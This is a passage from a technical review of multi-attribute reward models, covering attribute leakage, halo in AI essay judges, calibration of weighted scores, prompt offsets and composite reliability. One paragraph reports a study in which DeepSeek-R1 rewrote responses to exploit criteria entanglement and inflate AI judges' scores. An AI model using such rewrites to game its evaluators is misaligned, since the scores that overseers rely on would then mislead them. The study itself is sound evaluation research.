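The number of possible leaks grows quickly with the number of heads, from 20 off-diagonal entries in $L$ for five heads to 342 for ArmoRM's 19. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of scoring rubrics for language models, makes the similar point that each added criterion creates more ways for criteria to interfere with one another.

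If $L$ were known, users could correct for it by changing the weights. In the example, stated weights of 1.1 and −0.6 give effective weights of 0.8 and −0.6. But estimating $L$ requires responses in which one attribute changes while the others stay fixed, as in tests that degrade one attribute at a time. Using a single matrix is also a simplification, since a head could leak more on essays than on code.

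### How closely ArmoRM's heads agree

Tsoi and Dönmez report some of the few published correlations between the scores from ArmoRM's heads. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on the more helpful responses in HelpSteer and had it respond once to each of 400 prompts. They then calculated how strongly ArmoRM's helpfulness scores for these responses correlated with its scores for other attributes. They did the same for UltraFeedback with Alpaca-7B, another small model. The table compares these correlations with those between the original ratings in each dataset.

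| Attribute paired with helpfulness | Ratings by | Correlation in the ratings | Correlation in ArmoRM's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Humans | 0.853 | 0.981 |
| Coherence | Humans | 0.635 | 0.911 |
| Complexity | Humans | 0.236 | 0.095 |
| Verbosity | Humans | 0.256 | −0.162 |
| Honesty | GPT-4 | 0.635 | 0.854 |
| Instruction-following | GPT-4 | 0.698 | 0.879 |
| Truthfulness | GPT-4 | 0.615 | 0.810 |

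For the five attributes that describe quality, the heads' scores correlate much more strongly than the raters' scores did. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would random error in the ratings. Such error lowers the correlation between ratings, and a head that predicts the average rating smooths out much of it. If random error had shrunk the human correlation for coherence by 30%, it would account for the whole gap between 0.635 and 0.911. The correlations may also differ because the two columns describe different responses, written by different models.

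The change of sign for verbosity shows how much the responses can matter, since random error can weaken a correlation but can't normally reverse it. About 40% of the fine-tuned Llama model's responses contained a repeated run of four words. When Tsoi and Dönmez suppressed repetition, its average response shrank from 202 words to 88. Many of the long responses were probably long because the model repeated itself, and people would find those less helpful too.

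Helpfulness and correctness scores on these responses have a correlation of 0.98, so they share about 96% of their variance. Whatever the cause, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the ranking, and a weighting that subtracts one from the other depends on the roughly 4% they don't share.

Tsoi and Dönmez also found that repetition could distort conclusions about which qualities conflict. They used MODPO, a version of DPO for two objectives, to train models to balance helpfulness against a second quality. The models trained on UltraFeedback wrote up to about 970 words per response, and in some of these models, over 95% of responses repeated a four-word run. Tsoi and Dönmez then generated the responses again with a penalty on repetition and a ban on repeating any four-word run. The table shows the average changes.

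| | HelpSteer models | UltraFeedback models |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | −48.8% | −58.9% |
| Responses with repetition (percentage points) | −69.7 | −62.7 |
| Helpfulness score | −0.001 | +0.137 |
| Score for the second quality | −0.008 | +0.125 |

These are large changes for scores that mostly lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Before repetition control, the models trained on helpfulness and honesty scored below the starting model on both. After all responses were regenerated with repetition control, including the starting model's, the trained models scored higher on both at every weight tested. Instruction-following showed the same reversal. Truthfulness scores stayed below the starting model's, so repetition can't explain that conflict.

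The experiment doesn't establish that the heads are biased against repetition, because suppressing repetition also changed the wording and content, so the new responses may really be better. Tsoi and Dönmez say an independent evaluator would have to settle this. They suggest that GPT-4's ratings follow length more closely than HelpSteer's human ratings do, which might explain why only the UltraFeedback scores changed much. The tiny changes in the HelpSteer scores may also point to a problem. People would presumably notice when an answer stops repeating itself, so those heads may be insensitive to repetition, or a gain from less repetition may have cancelled a loss from shorter answers.

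### Halo in essay grading

Essay grading offers better evidence on halo, because trained people and AI judges both score different aspects of the same essay separately. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model graded every essay three times on five competencies. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data.

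The models' raw scores for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79 on average, but Sunkavalli doesn't treat this as evidence of halo, since a good writer tends to do well on several competencies. The audit instead uses a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the competency's difficulty. It then measures halo as the average correlation between the prediction errors for different competencies.

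The halo measure came to 0.264 for the AI judges. The ENEM data has no scores from identifiable human raters, so the planned comparison used trained raters of English essays from another collection, ASAP. Those raters' pooled figure was 0.148. The difference of 0.116 just exceeded the 0.10 margin Sunkavalli had set in advance, which suggested that AI judges have more halo than people.

A second check reversed this result. Sunkavalli had the AI judges grade the same English essays on the same traits as the human raters, and analysed both groups together. On one set of essays, the median AI judge scored 0.19 for halo, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other set, the median AI judge scored 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59. No AI judge scored higher for halo than the higher-scoring human rater on either set.

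The human raters' figures had been between 0 and 0.26 in the first comparison, so the measure depends heavily on which scores are included. Sunkavalli ran the second check only after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. Anyone comparing halo figures from different studies could easily repeat the mistake made in the first comparison.

A simpler experiment gives firmer evidence that some of the correlation is halo. Sunkavalli asked six of the cheaper models to score each of the five competencies in a separate call. The median halo figure fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the figure fell for five of the six models. The essays were the same in both conditions, so a real association between the competencies can't explain the drop. This test was not part of the original plan, and it doesn't show that the separate scores were more accurate.

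In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) study the same tendency in AI judges, which they call criteria entanglement. They had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite responses to exploit it, and counted a rewrite as successful if it raised the judge's score by a set amount. Averaged over five judges, 28% of the creative-writing rewrites succeeded, against a baseline of 11% for unaltered responses. For role-play, the figures were 18% and 12%.

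The role-play judges scored each dimension independently, and Li and colleagues think this is why the effect was smaller. That fits with Sunkavalli's result, but the two tasks also used different scoring systems and thresholds. The success rate is also only indirect evidence that a strength on one dimension raises the scores on others, because a rewrite may have raised the score by improving the text.

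Scoring attributes separately seems like a sensible precaution when collecting new ratings, though it takes more calls or more of the raters' time. It can't repair a reward model already trained on entangled ratings.

### Subtracting verbosity from the other scores

Wang and colleagues added ArmoRM's verbosity correction because most of its heads correlated strongly with the verbosity head. The correction replaces each score $s_i$ with

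$$s_i' = s_i - \lambda_i\, s_{\text{verbosity}}$$

They chose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with the verbosity score on UltraFeedback's responses.

This correction removes correlation whatever its source. Suppose the helpfulness head adds half a point per unit of verbosity, and the true attributes are unrelated and vary equally. With ordinary correlation as the criterion, the formula gives $\lambda = 0.5$, and the corrected score is exactly true helpfulness. Suppose instead that both heads are accurate and the true attributes correlate at 0.5, because thorough answers help people. The formula gives the same $\lambda$, but the corrected score is now helpfulness minus half of verbosity. If a user sets weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on verbosity, the effective weight on verbosity becomes −1.0, so the correction has introduced leakage that the original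 scores did not have.

The verbosity correction also depends on the responses used to choose $\lambda_i$. On Tsoi and Dönmez's responses, ArmoRM's helpfulness and verbosity scores correlated at −0.16. If those were uncorrected scores, subtracting some of the verbosity score would push the correlation further below zero. Wang and colleagues report RewardBench results only for the complete model, so the correction's contribution is unclear. Anyone who reads the raw heads, or combines them with their own weights, doesn't get the correction.

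### Editing the reward head

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edit the last layer of a trained reward model. This layer calculates the score as $w_r \cdot h$ from the network's internal representation $h$. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a small network to detect chosen features of a response, such as length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), from $h$.
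2. For each feature, find the direction $C$ in the internal representation that varies with it, and reduce the reward head's dependence on that direction: $w_r' = w_r - \lambda \frac{w_r \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$.
3. For a new set of responses, rank the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit changes the scores. Apply the edits at the top of the ranking.

The last step needs no information about which responses people prefer. Liu and colleagues tested the method on five reward models that each give a single overall score. Combining several edits raised accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench and 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict, three tests designed to expose superficial biases. The gain on Arena-StyleConflict only brought average accuracy from 33% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve.

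The edits also affected training. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote 274 words per response before reinforcement learning, 331 after training with one of the original reward models, and 285 after training with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5, acting as judge, rated the quality of its responses 4.53 out of 10 after training with the edited version and 4.29 after training with the original.

The method is an imperfect remedy for leakage between attributes. Developers have to name the features in advance, and the detectors are imprecise. On held-out data, their outputs had an average correlation of only 0.55 with the features they were meant to detect. The direction $C$ can also include real helpfulness if longer responses tend to be more helpful, a problem ArmoRM's correction shares. Finally, the method uses the edit strength that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on preference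 pairs too much, so it may not remove all the leakage.

Liu and colleagues did not test any models with separate attribute heads. The same formula could apply to such heads because they are also linear, but each would need its own edits. Removing length from a helpfulness head might be useful, while removing it from a verbosity head could destroy much of what that head should measure.

### Training attribute heads together with overall preference

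*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ties the attributes more closely to overall preference instead of trying to separate them. Its model, SMORM, has a preference head trained on pairs and several attribute heads trained on ratings, all attached to the same network. Training minimises the sum of the Bradley-Terry loss and the squared error on the ratings. The idea is that preference pairs are plentiful and detailed ratings are scarce, so the pairs can help the network learn a better internal representation for both tasks.

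The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the response with the higher average attribute score wins. The preference pairs come from the Unified-Feedback collection.

| Base model | Preference pairs | Ratings | Attribute heads alone | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 400,000 | UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 80.7 |
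| Mistral 7B | 40,000 | HelpSteer2 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Extra data doesn't fully account for these large gains. In a smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Zhang and colleagues built the preference pairs from the attribute ratings themselves, and joint training still added 5.5 points with HelpSteer2 and 6.3 with UltraFeedback.

SMORM also selected the best of up to 405 responses to prompts from a different source than its training data, and a larger reward model evaluated the selections. They kept improving as the number of candidates grew, whether SMORM used its preference head alone or an average of the preference and attribute scores.

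All of these tests measure overall preference. An equal average is also only one weighting, with all weights positive, and with HelpSteer2 it rewards verbosity as much as helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues trained a gating network to set the weights, and an 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's 90.4% on RewardBench with 20,000 rated responses instead of 585,400. But this network learned its weights from preference pairs too. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the individual scores are accurate or would work if the signs of their weights were reversed.

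SMORM's theory has the same restriction. One theorem states that, once both kinds of head have been trained to their optimum,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} s_i(x,y) \;\ge\; c\, r(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is the preference score, $K$ is the number of attribute heads, and $c$ and $\varepsilon$ are constants. A high preference score thus guarantees a minimum for the average attribute score. The theorem assumes that the attributes, taken together, correlate positively with overall preference. More precisely, let $\alpha_i$ be the average lead of preferred responses over rejected ones on attribute score $i$. The sum of the $\alpha_i$ must not be negative.

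That is a reasonable assumption for an average of mostly desirable qualities. For any other weighting, the same argument would need $\sum_i w_i \alpha_i \ge 0$. Suppose preferred responses lead by 1 point on helpfulness and 0.8 on verbosity. The sum is 0.32 for respective weights of 0.8 and −0.6, but −0.27 for 0.447 and −0.894. With the second pair of weights, a higher preference score would lower the guaranteed minimum instead of raising it.

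Joint training could plausibly make the scores better for ordinary weightings and worse for unusual ones, though Zhang and colleagues' experiments don't test this. If it makes every attribute score partly reflect overall preference, the helpfulness score may suffer little, because helpfulness is much of what people prefer. But a verbosity score that rises with overall preference has roughly the fault in the half-unit example. The fault would go unnoticed when all the weights are positive and cause trouble when someone gives verbosity a negative weight to get shorter responses.

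Overall preference could also depend on features that no attribute describes. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI judges' scores on individual criteria explain between 10% and 74% of the variance in their overall verdicts, depending on the judge. The unexplained variance can include random error, but some of it may reflect a preference for things the criteria leave out.

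ArmoRM ties its heads to preference even more directly. Wang and colleagues started with a network already trained on preference pairs, froze it, and fitted only the final layer to the attribute ratings. Every head therefore uses a representation trained to judge overall preference. This might help explain why ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness scores are almost interchangeable, though real similarity between the two qualities and a halo effect in the ratings could also contribute.

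There are reasonable arguments against this worry. The squared error still penalises a verbosity head for wrong scores, and a large network can represent preference and verbosity at the same time. Zhang and colleagues also give an approximate argument that joint training lowers the error of both kinds of head. If it lowers the error of each attribute score separately, results under unusual weightings could improve too. Testing this would require training the same attribute heads with and without preference pairs, then comparing both versions with independent ratings at weights such as 0.8 and −0.6.

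## Calibration of single scores and of their weighted sum

A head can respond only to its own attribute and still give scores that are consistently too high or too spread out. Calibration rules out both errors. For example, the responses that a calibrated helpfulness head scores 3 have a true helpfulness of 3 on average.

### Marginal calibration, joint calibration and ranking

With marginal calibration, each head passes this test on its own:

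$$\mathbb{E}[a_i \mid s_i] = s_i$$

Joint calibration is stricter, because it compares only responses that match on every score:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_k] = s_i$$

Under joint calibration, responses that score 3 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity must average 3 in true helpfulness and 1 in true verbosity, and the same must hold for every other combination of scores. Joint calibration implies marginal calibration, but the converse does not hold.

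The distinction comes from research on classifiers, which give a probability to each of several labels. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the label-by-label version to Zadrozny and Elkan in 2002. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists full, canonical and strong calibration as other names for the stricter version. Some work on reward models uses "calibrated" differently. In *InfAlign* (2024), a calibrated reward is one that matches the response's rank among other responses to the same prompt.

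Calibration is also different from ranking accuracy. Doubling every score ruins calibration but doesn't change any ranking. A head that gives every response the average rating is perfectly calibrated but can't rank anything. However, *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested reward models on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses, and found that well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, though the correlation was imperfect.

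Landesberg (2026) points out in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* that best-of-n depends on how the scores rank the responses to a prompt, not on their absolute calibration. But for a weighted sum, the size of the gaps between each head's scores for those responses also matters.

### From scores to sums

Joint calibration carries over to every weighting. Taking the average of the true weighted value $A_w$ over responses with the same full set of scores gives

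$$\mathbb{E}[A_w \mid s_1, \dots, s_k] = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, \mathbb{E}[a_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_k] = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i s_i = S_w$$

Different sets of scores can have the same weighted sum $S_w$. The true value $A_w$ averages $S_w$ for each of these sets, so it also averages $S_w$ over all of them together, which gives $\mathbb{E}[A_w \mid S_w] = S_w$. The proof works for weights of any size or sign.

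Marginal calibration, in which each score is calibrated separately, does not guarantee that a weighted sum of the scores is calibrated. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum, 2024) gives the example of a classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated. Their sum can still be far from the actual chance that the picture shows a cat or a dog.

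An example with two heads shows how poorly calibrated a weighted sum can be. Suppose two attributes always have the same true value $t$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. Each head receives a signal equal to $t$ plus its own independent noise, also with variance 1, and outputs half of that signal. All quantities are normally distributed.

Each head is calibrated on its own. Half of the variance in its signal is noise, so the best estimate of $t$ from one signal is half of that signal. The best estimate from both signals is a third of their sum. If both heads output 1, their signals are both 2, and $t$ averages 4/3. The predicted sum is then 2, but the true sum averages 8/3, a third larger, because halving each signal shrinks the estimate too much when the two signals agree.

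The difference between the scores is worse calibrated. If one head outputs 1 and the other outputs 0, the predicted difference is 1, but both attributes average 2/3 and their true difference is zero. The true difference is zero for every response, so any predicted difference is noise.

For a weighting of length one, the true weighted value rises on average by $2m/(m+1)$ for each point of weighted score, where $m = (w_1+w_2)^2$. If the weighted score were calibrated, this rise would be 1.

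| Weight on first score | Weight on second score | True points per predicted point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.96 | −0.28 | 0.63 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 |

The error for the plain sum wouldn't affect best-of-n, since multiplying every total by 4/3 leaves the order unchanged. It would matter if a developer compared the total with a fixed threshold or added a third attribute to it. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, a response predicted to lead by 10 points actually leads by less than one. Both heads could have passed a calibration check despite this error.

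Information about each attribute separately is also not enough to determine how uncertain the total is. Dorka trained heads to predict several quantiles of each attribute and combined them level by level, so that the 90th percentile of the total is the weighted sum of the attributes' 90th percentiles. This is correct only if the attributes rise and fall together. For two independent attributes with standard deviations of 1 and weights of 0.5, the total has a standard deviation of 0.71, but the formula gives 1. The error doesn't affect the average, so a benchmark that ranks responses by their average score can't reveal it. It could matter in Dorka's risk-averse training, which uses the whole predicted distribution.

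### Are real heads jointly calibrated?

Heads that share a network may do better than the two in the example because they can use the same information. Suppose a developer fits linear heads by least squares, with an intercept, to responses rated on every attribute. Each head's errors are then uncorrelated with every entry of the network's internal representation, since otherwise a small change to the head would reduce its squared error. Every weighted score is a combination of those entries, so the errors are uncorrelated with it too. On the training data, the weighted rating therefore rises by exactly one point on average per point of weighted score, at any weighting.

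This is somewhat weaker than joint calibration, because a relationship can have the right average slope and still curve. It also doesn't cover new responses, and it requires every head to learn from the same responses, which ArmoRM's and DPA's heads did not. Separate reward models for each attribute are even closer to the two-head example. If the ratings contain a halo effect, heads can be perfectly calibrated to the ratings but not to the attributes.

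Checking joint calibration directly is hard. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed to distinguish a jointly calibrated classifier from one that is far from calibrated grows exponentially with the number of labels. A similar problem arises with reward heads. If scores are rounded to five levels, five heads have 3,125 possible combinations and ArmoRM's 19 heads have about 19 trillion, while HelpSteer2's validation set has about 1,000 responses.

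Checking a single weighting is much easier. A developer can compute the weighted score and weighted rating of each response, group responses with similar weighted scores, and compare each group's average score with its average rating. For classifiers, Gopalan and colleagues propose an intermediate standard that covers the sum over any subset of labels. For a fixed tolerance, the number of examples it needs grows only polynomially with the number of labels. A version for reward heads might be practical, but it would have to handle scores that aren't probabilities.

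No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether several reward heads are jointly calibrated, or whether their weighted sum stays calibrated as the weights change. Existing measurements mostly cover a single score and usually report expected calibration error, which is the gap between predicted and actual values, averaged over bins of scores. *WildReward* (2026) reports an error of 2.76% for the predicted chance that one response beats another, after fitting two parameters to half of the test data. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), 100 labels were enough to reduce a judge's error on individual reasoning steps from 0.073 to 0.011, and one calibration worked across domains except code. These results suggest that a single score is easy to calibrate, but they don't show that a weighted sum of calibrated scores is also calibrated.

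Two papers come closer to testing whether the weighted sum stays calibrated when the weights change, but neither does so. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) trains a language model to predict a judge's scores for its own responses on five attributes, including complexity and verbosity. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) calibrates a language model's answers to several evaluation questions against human judges, then combines the answers into an overall assessment.

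*ReWorld* (2026), which scores generated videos for robotics, trains its four heads with a Bradley-Terry loss on their weighted sum, using the same weights it later uses to score videos. Without this loss, the heads could have incompatible scales, with one ranging from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 1 to 5. The loss helps at the training weights, but not necessarily at others.

### What a weight means depends on the units

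How much a score affects the weighted sum depends on its spread as well as its weight. Suppose that, among 16 responses to a prompt, the standard deviation is 5 points for helpfulness scores and 15 for verbosity scores. With weights of 0.8 and −0.6, a typical difference in helpfulness moves the total by 4 points and a typical difference in verbosity moves it by 9, so verbosity determines most of the choices even though its weight is smaller in magnitude.

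Dividing each score by its standard deviation would give helpfulness more influence than verbosity, but it would also change the trade-off the user asked for. One point of helpfulness would offset 4 points of verbosity instead of 1.33. The user might want either trade-off, so a direction such as 0.8 and −0.6 is incomplete unless the user knows the units. Changing the units preserves the trade-off only if the weights change to match. For example, moving a score from a 0–4 scale to a 0–100 scale requires dividing its weight by 25.

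Normalising also undoes part of what calibration achieves. A calibrated head stays close to the average when its evidence is weak, so a noisy head's scores have a small spread and little influence on the total. In the two-head example, each score has a standard deviation of 0.71, while the true attribute's is 1. If the noise had a variance of 3, a calibrated head would output a quarter of its signal, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Scaling that score to a standard deviation of 1 would double the noisy head's influence.

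This matters in reinforcement learning, where several recent methods change how rewards combine. GRPO adds the weighted rewards and then divides the total by its standard deviation within the group of responses, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them. Responses with equal weighted sums may then no longer tie, as *BalCapRL* (2026) shows for a similar method. In the example above, a lead of 6 points on helpfulness and a lead of 8 points on brevity each add 4.8 to the weighted sum. After normalisation, they add 0.96 and 0.32.

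*BalCapRL* presents this as an advantage because training can distinguish responses whose weighted sums are equal. However, the effective weighting differs from the stated one and changes from prompt to prompt with the spread of the scores. When responses to a prompt are nearly identical on some attribute, most of the remaining spread may be noise, which the division amplifies. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument about a single reward, and removing the division in its experiments improved both the quality and the diversity of responses.

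*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum and replaces only the divisor, which is the same for every response in a group, so the trade-off between rewards doesn't change. In the paper's example with three rewards, a single reward on a large scale accounts for 91% of the usual divisor's variance. The new divisor uses correlations instead, so the size of each update no longer depends mainly on that reward.

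Converting scores to ranks doesn't solve the problem of units either. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) study judges that all rate the same quality. They note that ranks alone don't justify adding the judges' scores, and recommend fitting each judge's scores to a common target on held-out data. For heads that measure different attributes, fitting each one separately would calibrate each score only on its own (marginal calibration).

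### Offsets between prompts

Scores trained on pairs have no fixed zero, so training can add any amount $c(x)$ to all of a prompt's scores without changing the loss. With several heads trained this way, each has its own free offset, and the weighted score of every response to the prompt shifts by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, c_i(x)$$

This shift can't affect best-of-n under any weighting, because all the candidates answer the same prompt. It can change the outcome when a developer compares responses to different prompts, for example to keep the top 30% of a dataset or everything above a threshold. The weights then matter too, because a shift that two heads share cancels under opposite weights, as a shared length bias does.

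The offset can affect formulas that aren't plain sums even when comparing responses to the same prompt. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) apply a curved function to each reward before adding them, so that excellence on one attribute can't fully make up for failure on another. They first subtract the score of a reference response to the same prompt, which removes the offset.

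Regression on ratings penalises a wrong offset, at least on the training prompts. In practice, pairwise training doesn't produce arbitrary offsets either. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) averaged a reward model's scores over 32 responses to each prompt and tried to predict that average from the prompt alone. For one pairwise-trained reward model, a linear predictor explained 46% to 59% of the variance, depending on which language model wrote the responses. The researchers suggest that a network fine-tuned on many prompts, with only a few responses to each, may learn one scale for all prompts because that is easiest.

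Differences between prompts can also make a scorer look better than it is. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The scores correlated with reference labels at 0.47 overall, but only at 0.27 within prompts. Picking the response GPT-5 scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect selector would have. Anyone validating a weighted score for best-of-n should therefore measure agreement within prompts.

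### Poolwise

Selecting across prompts needs a different test, which *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) provides. It pools the responses to many prompts, keeps a fixed share with the highest scores, and measures the average quality of the kept responses with ratings or checks that the scorer did not produce. It reports accuracy within prompts separately. The main test uses 378 prompts from HelpSteer's validation set, each with four responses rated from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, and keeps 30% of the responses.

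They first tested whether training on each prompt's average rating improves selection. For a group of $n$ responses to one prompt, let $e_j$ be the error in the score of response $j$. The usual squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(e_j - \bar{e})^2 + \bar{e}^{\,2}$$

The first part depends only on differences within the prompt. The second is the squared gap between the prompt's average score and its average rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models with the correct averages, with averages shuffled among prompts, or without the second part. They trained each version five times on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts and tested it on 1,123 new prompts.

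| Model size | Result | Correct averages | Shuffled averages | No averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Mean rating of kept responses | 3.297 | 3.175 | 3.202 |
| 0.6 billion | Accuracy within prompts | 73.4% | 73.7% | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion | Mean rating of kept responses | 3.345 | 3.234 | 3.226 |
| 1.7 billion | Accuracy within prompts | 75.3% | 74.7% | 76.1% |

Random selection would give 2.85, and sorting by the ratings themselves would give 3.81. The models trained with correct averages gave the best selection in every matched run, even though those trained without averages were slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt. A developer who compared these models only on pairwise accuracy would have picked the wrong one for filtering data.

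The correct averages also gave better results when training used HelpSteer2's preference pairs. At 1.7 billion parameters, the responses kept using them were rated 0.18 points higher than those kept using a Bradley-Terry model. This comparison isolates the effect of the averages less clearly, because the models also differed in how well they ranked responses within prompts.

In the second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the prompt offsets from six existing reward models. They had two small language models each write six new responses to every prompt, then subtracted the average score of those 12 responses from the scores of the original four. This centering leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. The table shows the mean helpfulness rating of the kept responses.

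| Reward model | Trained on | Before centering | After centering | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 3.27 | 2.94 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 3.24 | 2.98 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 3.20 | 3.06 | −0.15 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | −0.13 |
| DPA's reward model | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | −0.07 |

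Random selection gives 2.83 here, so centering removed about three quarters of the first model's advantage over chance and about a seventh of that of DPA's model. After centering, the selector kept fewer responses to prompts with good candidates and more to prompts with poor ones. So the offsets of the pairwise-trained models contained useful information about quality, even though their training objective did not require it.

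Centering also hurt all six models on tests of compliance with precise instructions. On news summaries, it clearly hurt four of them and barely changed ArmoRM's result. It is less clear that better selection leads to better language models. In a preliminary experiment, models fine-tuned on data selected with and without centering performed about equally well, but the judges were too inconsistent to rule out a difference.

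Offsets can be useful without being calibrated. On HelpSteer2, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores, but roughly none of the variance in human helpfulness ratings. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 46% to 60% of the responses in HelpSteer2.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the three attribute models on their helpfulness heads alone, so *Poolwise* does not test unusual weightings. But one of its side measurements suggests that combining heads can change how scores compare across prompts. On HelpSteer2, 51% of the variance in ArmoRM's helpfulness score lay between prompts, compared with 81% for its combined score. ArmoRM's weights vary with the prompt, which may contribute to this difference because responses to different prompts can get different totals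 even if their attribute scores are identical.

The human ratings suggest another problem with penalising verbosity. In HelpSteer's training data, differences between prompts account for 46% of the variance in verbosity ratings, but 24% of the variance in helpfulness ratings. Even with perfectly calibrated heads, a selector that pools these responses across prompts and gives verbosity a weight of −0.6 would tend to keep answers to prompts that call for short answers, whether or not those answers are concise for their prompts. HelpSteer2's verbosity ratings show almost no variance between prompts, perhaps because its raters judged verbosity relative to the prompt.

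## How the weighting changes the share of noise

The share of noise in a weighted score depends on the weights as well as the heads. Some weights cancel the real differences between responses but leave the errors in place, so a score can be right on average and still consist mostly of noise.

### The reliability formula

Suppose each score is the true attribute plus an error, $s_i = a_i + e_i$, and the errors are unrelated to the true values. The variance of a score is then the true variance plus the error variance, and the score's reliability is the true variance divided by the total. A reliability of 0.8 means that real differences between responses account for 80% of the variance.

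With several scores, the variances alone are not enough, because attributes can rise and fall together. A covariance matrix records this. Its diagonal holds the variance of each attribute, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the correlation between attributes $i$ and $j$ multiplied by their standard deviations. Let $T$ be the covariance matrix of the true attributes and $E$ that of the errors. For two attributes, the true variance of a weighted score is

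$$w^\top T w = w_1^2\,T_{11} + w_2^2\,T_{22} + 2\,w_1 w_2\,T_{12}$$

If the attributes rise together, the last term adds variance when the weights have the same sign and removes it when they have opposite signs. The error variance $w^\top E w$ has the same form, so the reliability of the weighted score is

$$\rho(w) = \frac{w^\top T w}{w^\top T w + w^\top E w}$$

This is also the squared correlation between the weighted score and the true weighted value.

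Psychologists worked this out for batteries of mental tests. Mosier (1943) derived the general formula in *On the Reliability of a Weighted Composite*. Later work concentrated on difference scores, because researchers measured learning by subtracting a pupil's first test score from the second. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change": Or Should We?*, advised most researchers to frame their questions without difference scores. Rogosa and Willett (1983) replied, in *Demonstrating the Reliability of the Difference Score in the Measurement of Change*, that a difference score can be reliable if people's true values change by different amounts. Helpfulness minus verbosity is also a difference score, and its reliability depends on how much the true difference between the two attributes varies across responses.

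### Two attributes that rise together

Suppose two scores each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, and their true values correlate at 0.9. Each score then has a true variance of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2, and the true covariance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the errors are independent,

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.72 \\ 0.72 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

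Adding the scores gives a true variance of 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.44 = 3.04 and an error variance of 0.4, so the reliability is 3.04/3.44 = 0.88. Subtracting one from the other gives a true variance of 0.8 + 0.8 − 1.44 = 0.16. The error variance is still 0.4 because independent errors don't cancel. The reliability therefore falls to 0.16/0.56 = 0.29.

The heads are the same in both cases. If all the quantities are normally distributed, the higher-scoring of two random responses is truly better 89% of the time under equal weights and 68% of the time under opposite weights.

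Errors in different scores are often not independent. Heads on one network share an internal representation, so a misleading feature can raise both scores at once, and the halo effect makes a rater's errors on different qualities similar. An error that raises both scores equally is doubled in their sum and cancels in their difference. If the errors correlate at 0.5, their covariance is 0.1. The error variance of the sum then rises to 0.6 and its reliability drops to 0.84, while the error variance of the difference falls to 0.2 and its reliability rises to 0.44.

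| Weight on first score | Weight on second score | Reliability, independent errors | Reliability, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
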